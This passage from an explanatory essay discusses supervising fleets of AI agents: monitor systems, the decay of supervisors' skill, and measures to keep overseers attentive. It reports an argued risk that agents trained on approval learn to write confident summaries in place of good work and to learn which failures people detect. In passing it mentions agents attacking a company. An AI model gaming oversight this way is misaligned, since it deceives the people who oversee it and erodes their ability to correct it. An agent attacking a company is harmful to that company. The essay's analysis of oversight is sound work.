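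The monitor is also an AI system that somebody has to command. People can test it by planting errors and counting how many it finds, so this need not lead to an endless chain of monitors. But the supervisor would see the fleet mostly through the monitor, much as Billings's pilots came to rely on the alerts that airlines had installed as a second line of defence.

### What supervising does to the supervisor

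Mitchell and colleagues raise a more troubling objection, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Even if the shop's supervisor handled returns herself for ten years, she may no longer notice an odd refund after two years of watching agents do the work. Her successor, who has never handled a return, may never learn to notice one.

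They also describe how this decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train agents on signs of user approval. A tired supervisor tends to approve whatever has a confident, readable summary, so the training may reward such summaries more than good work. Agents may also learn which failures people are likely to detect.

The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and much of what they cite concerns individuals using chatbots or programming tools, including some users' own accounts of losing concentration. The three present the feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it in a fleet of agents. Two of them work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, though their argument does not depend on the attack.

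They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This is persuasive for a supervisor who approves individual actions, but less so for one who commands a fleet by setting limits and reviewing samples, because she is not trying to follow 40 plans at once. She still needs to know the work well enough to choose the limits, and the loss of skill affects that too.

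The shop could slow the decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, share long duties in shifts and have no targets that reward quick approval. If the supervisor handled returns herself every Friday, she would keep her skill and also meet customers whose cases the agents' rules do not cover. The shop would have to pay a second supervisor to oversee the agents on Fridays, or leave them off that day.

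To check whether a worker overseeing 40 agents is still paying attention, her employer could plant errors among the agents' actions, time her reviews, and track whether she disagrees with the agents less often as the day goes on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest all three measures but admit that they amount to workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge her performance. Software would measure how long she looked at each alarm, while the agents set the pace of her shift. The Committee included workers' own autonomy in the human-in-command principle in 2017 to prevent that kind of job.
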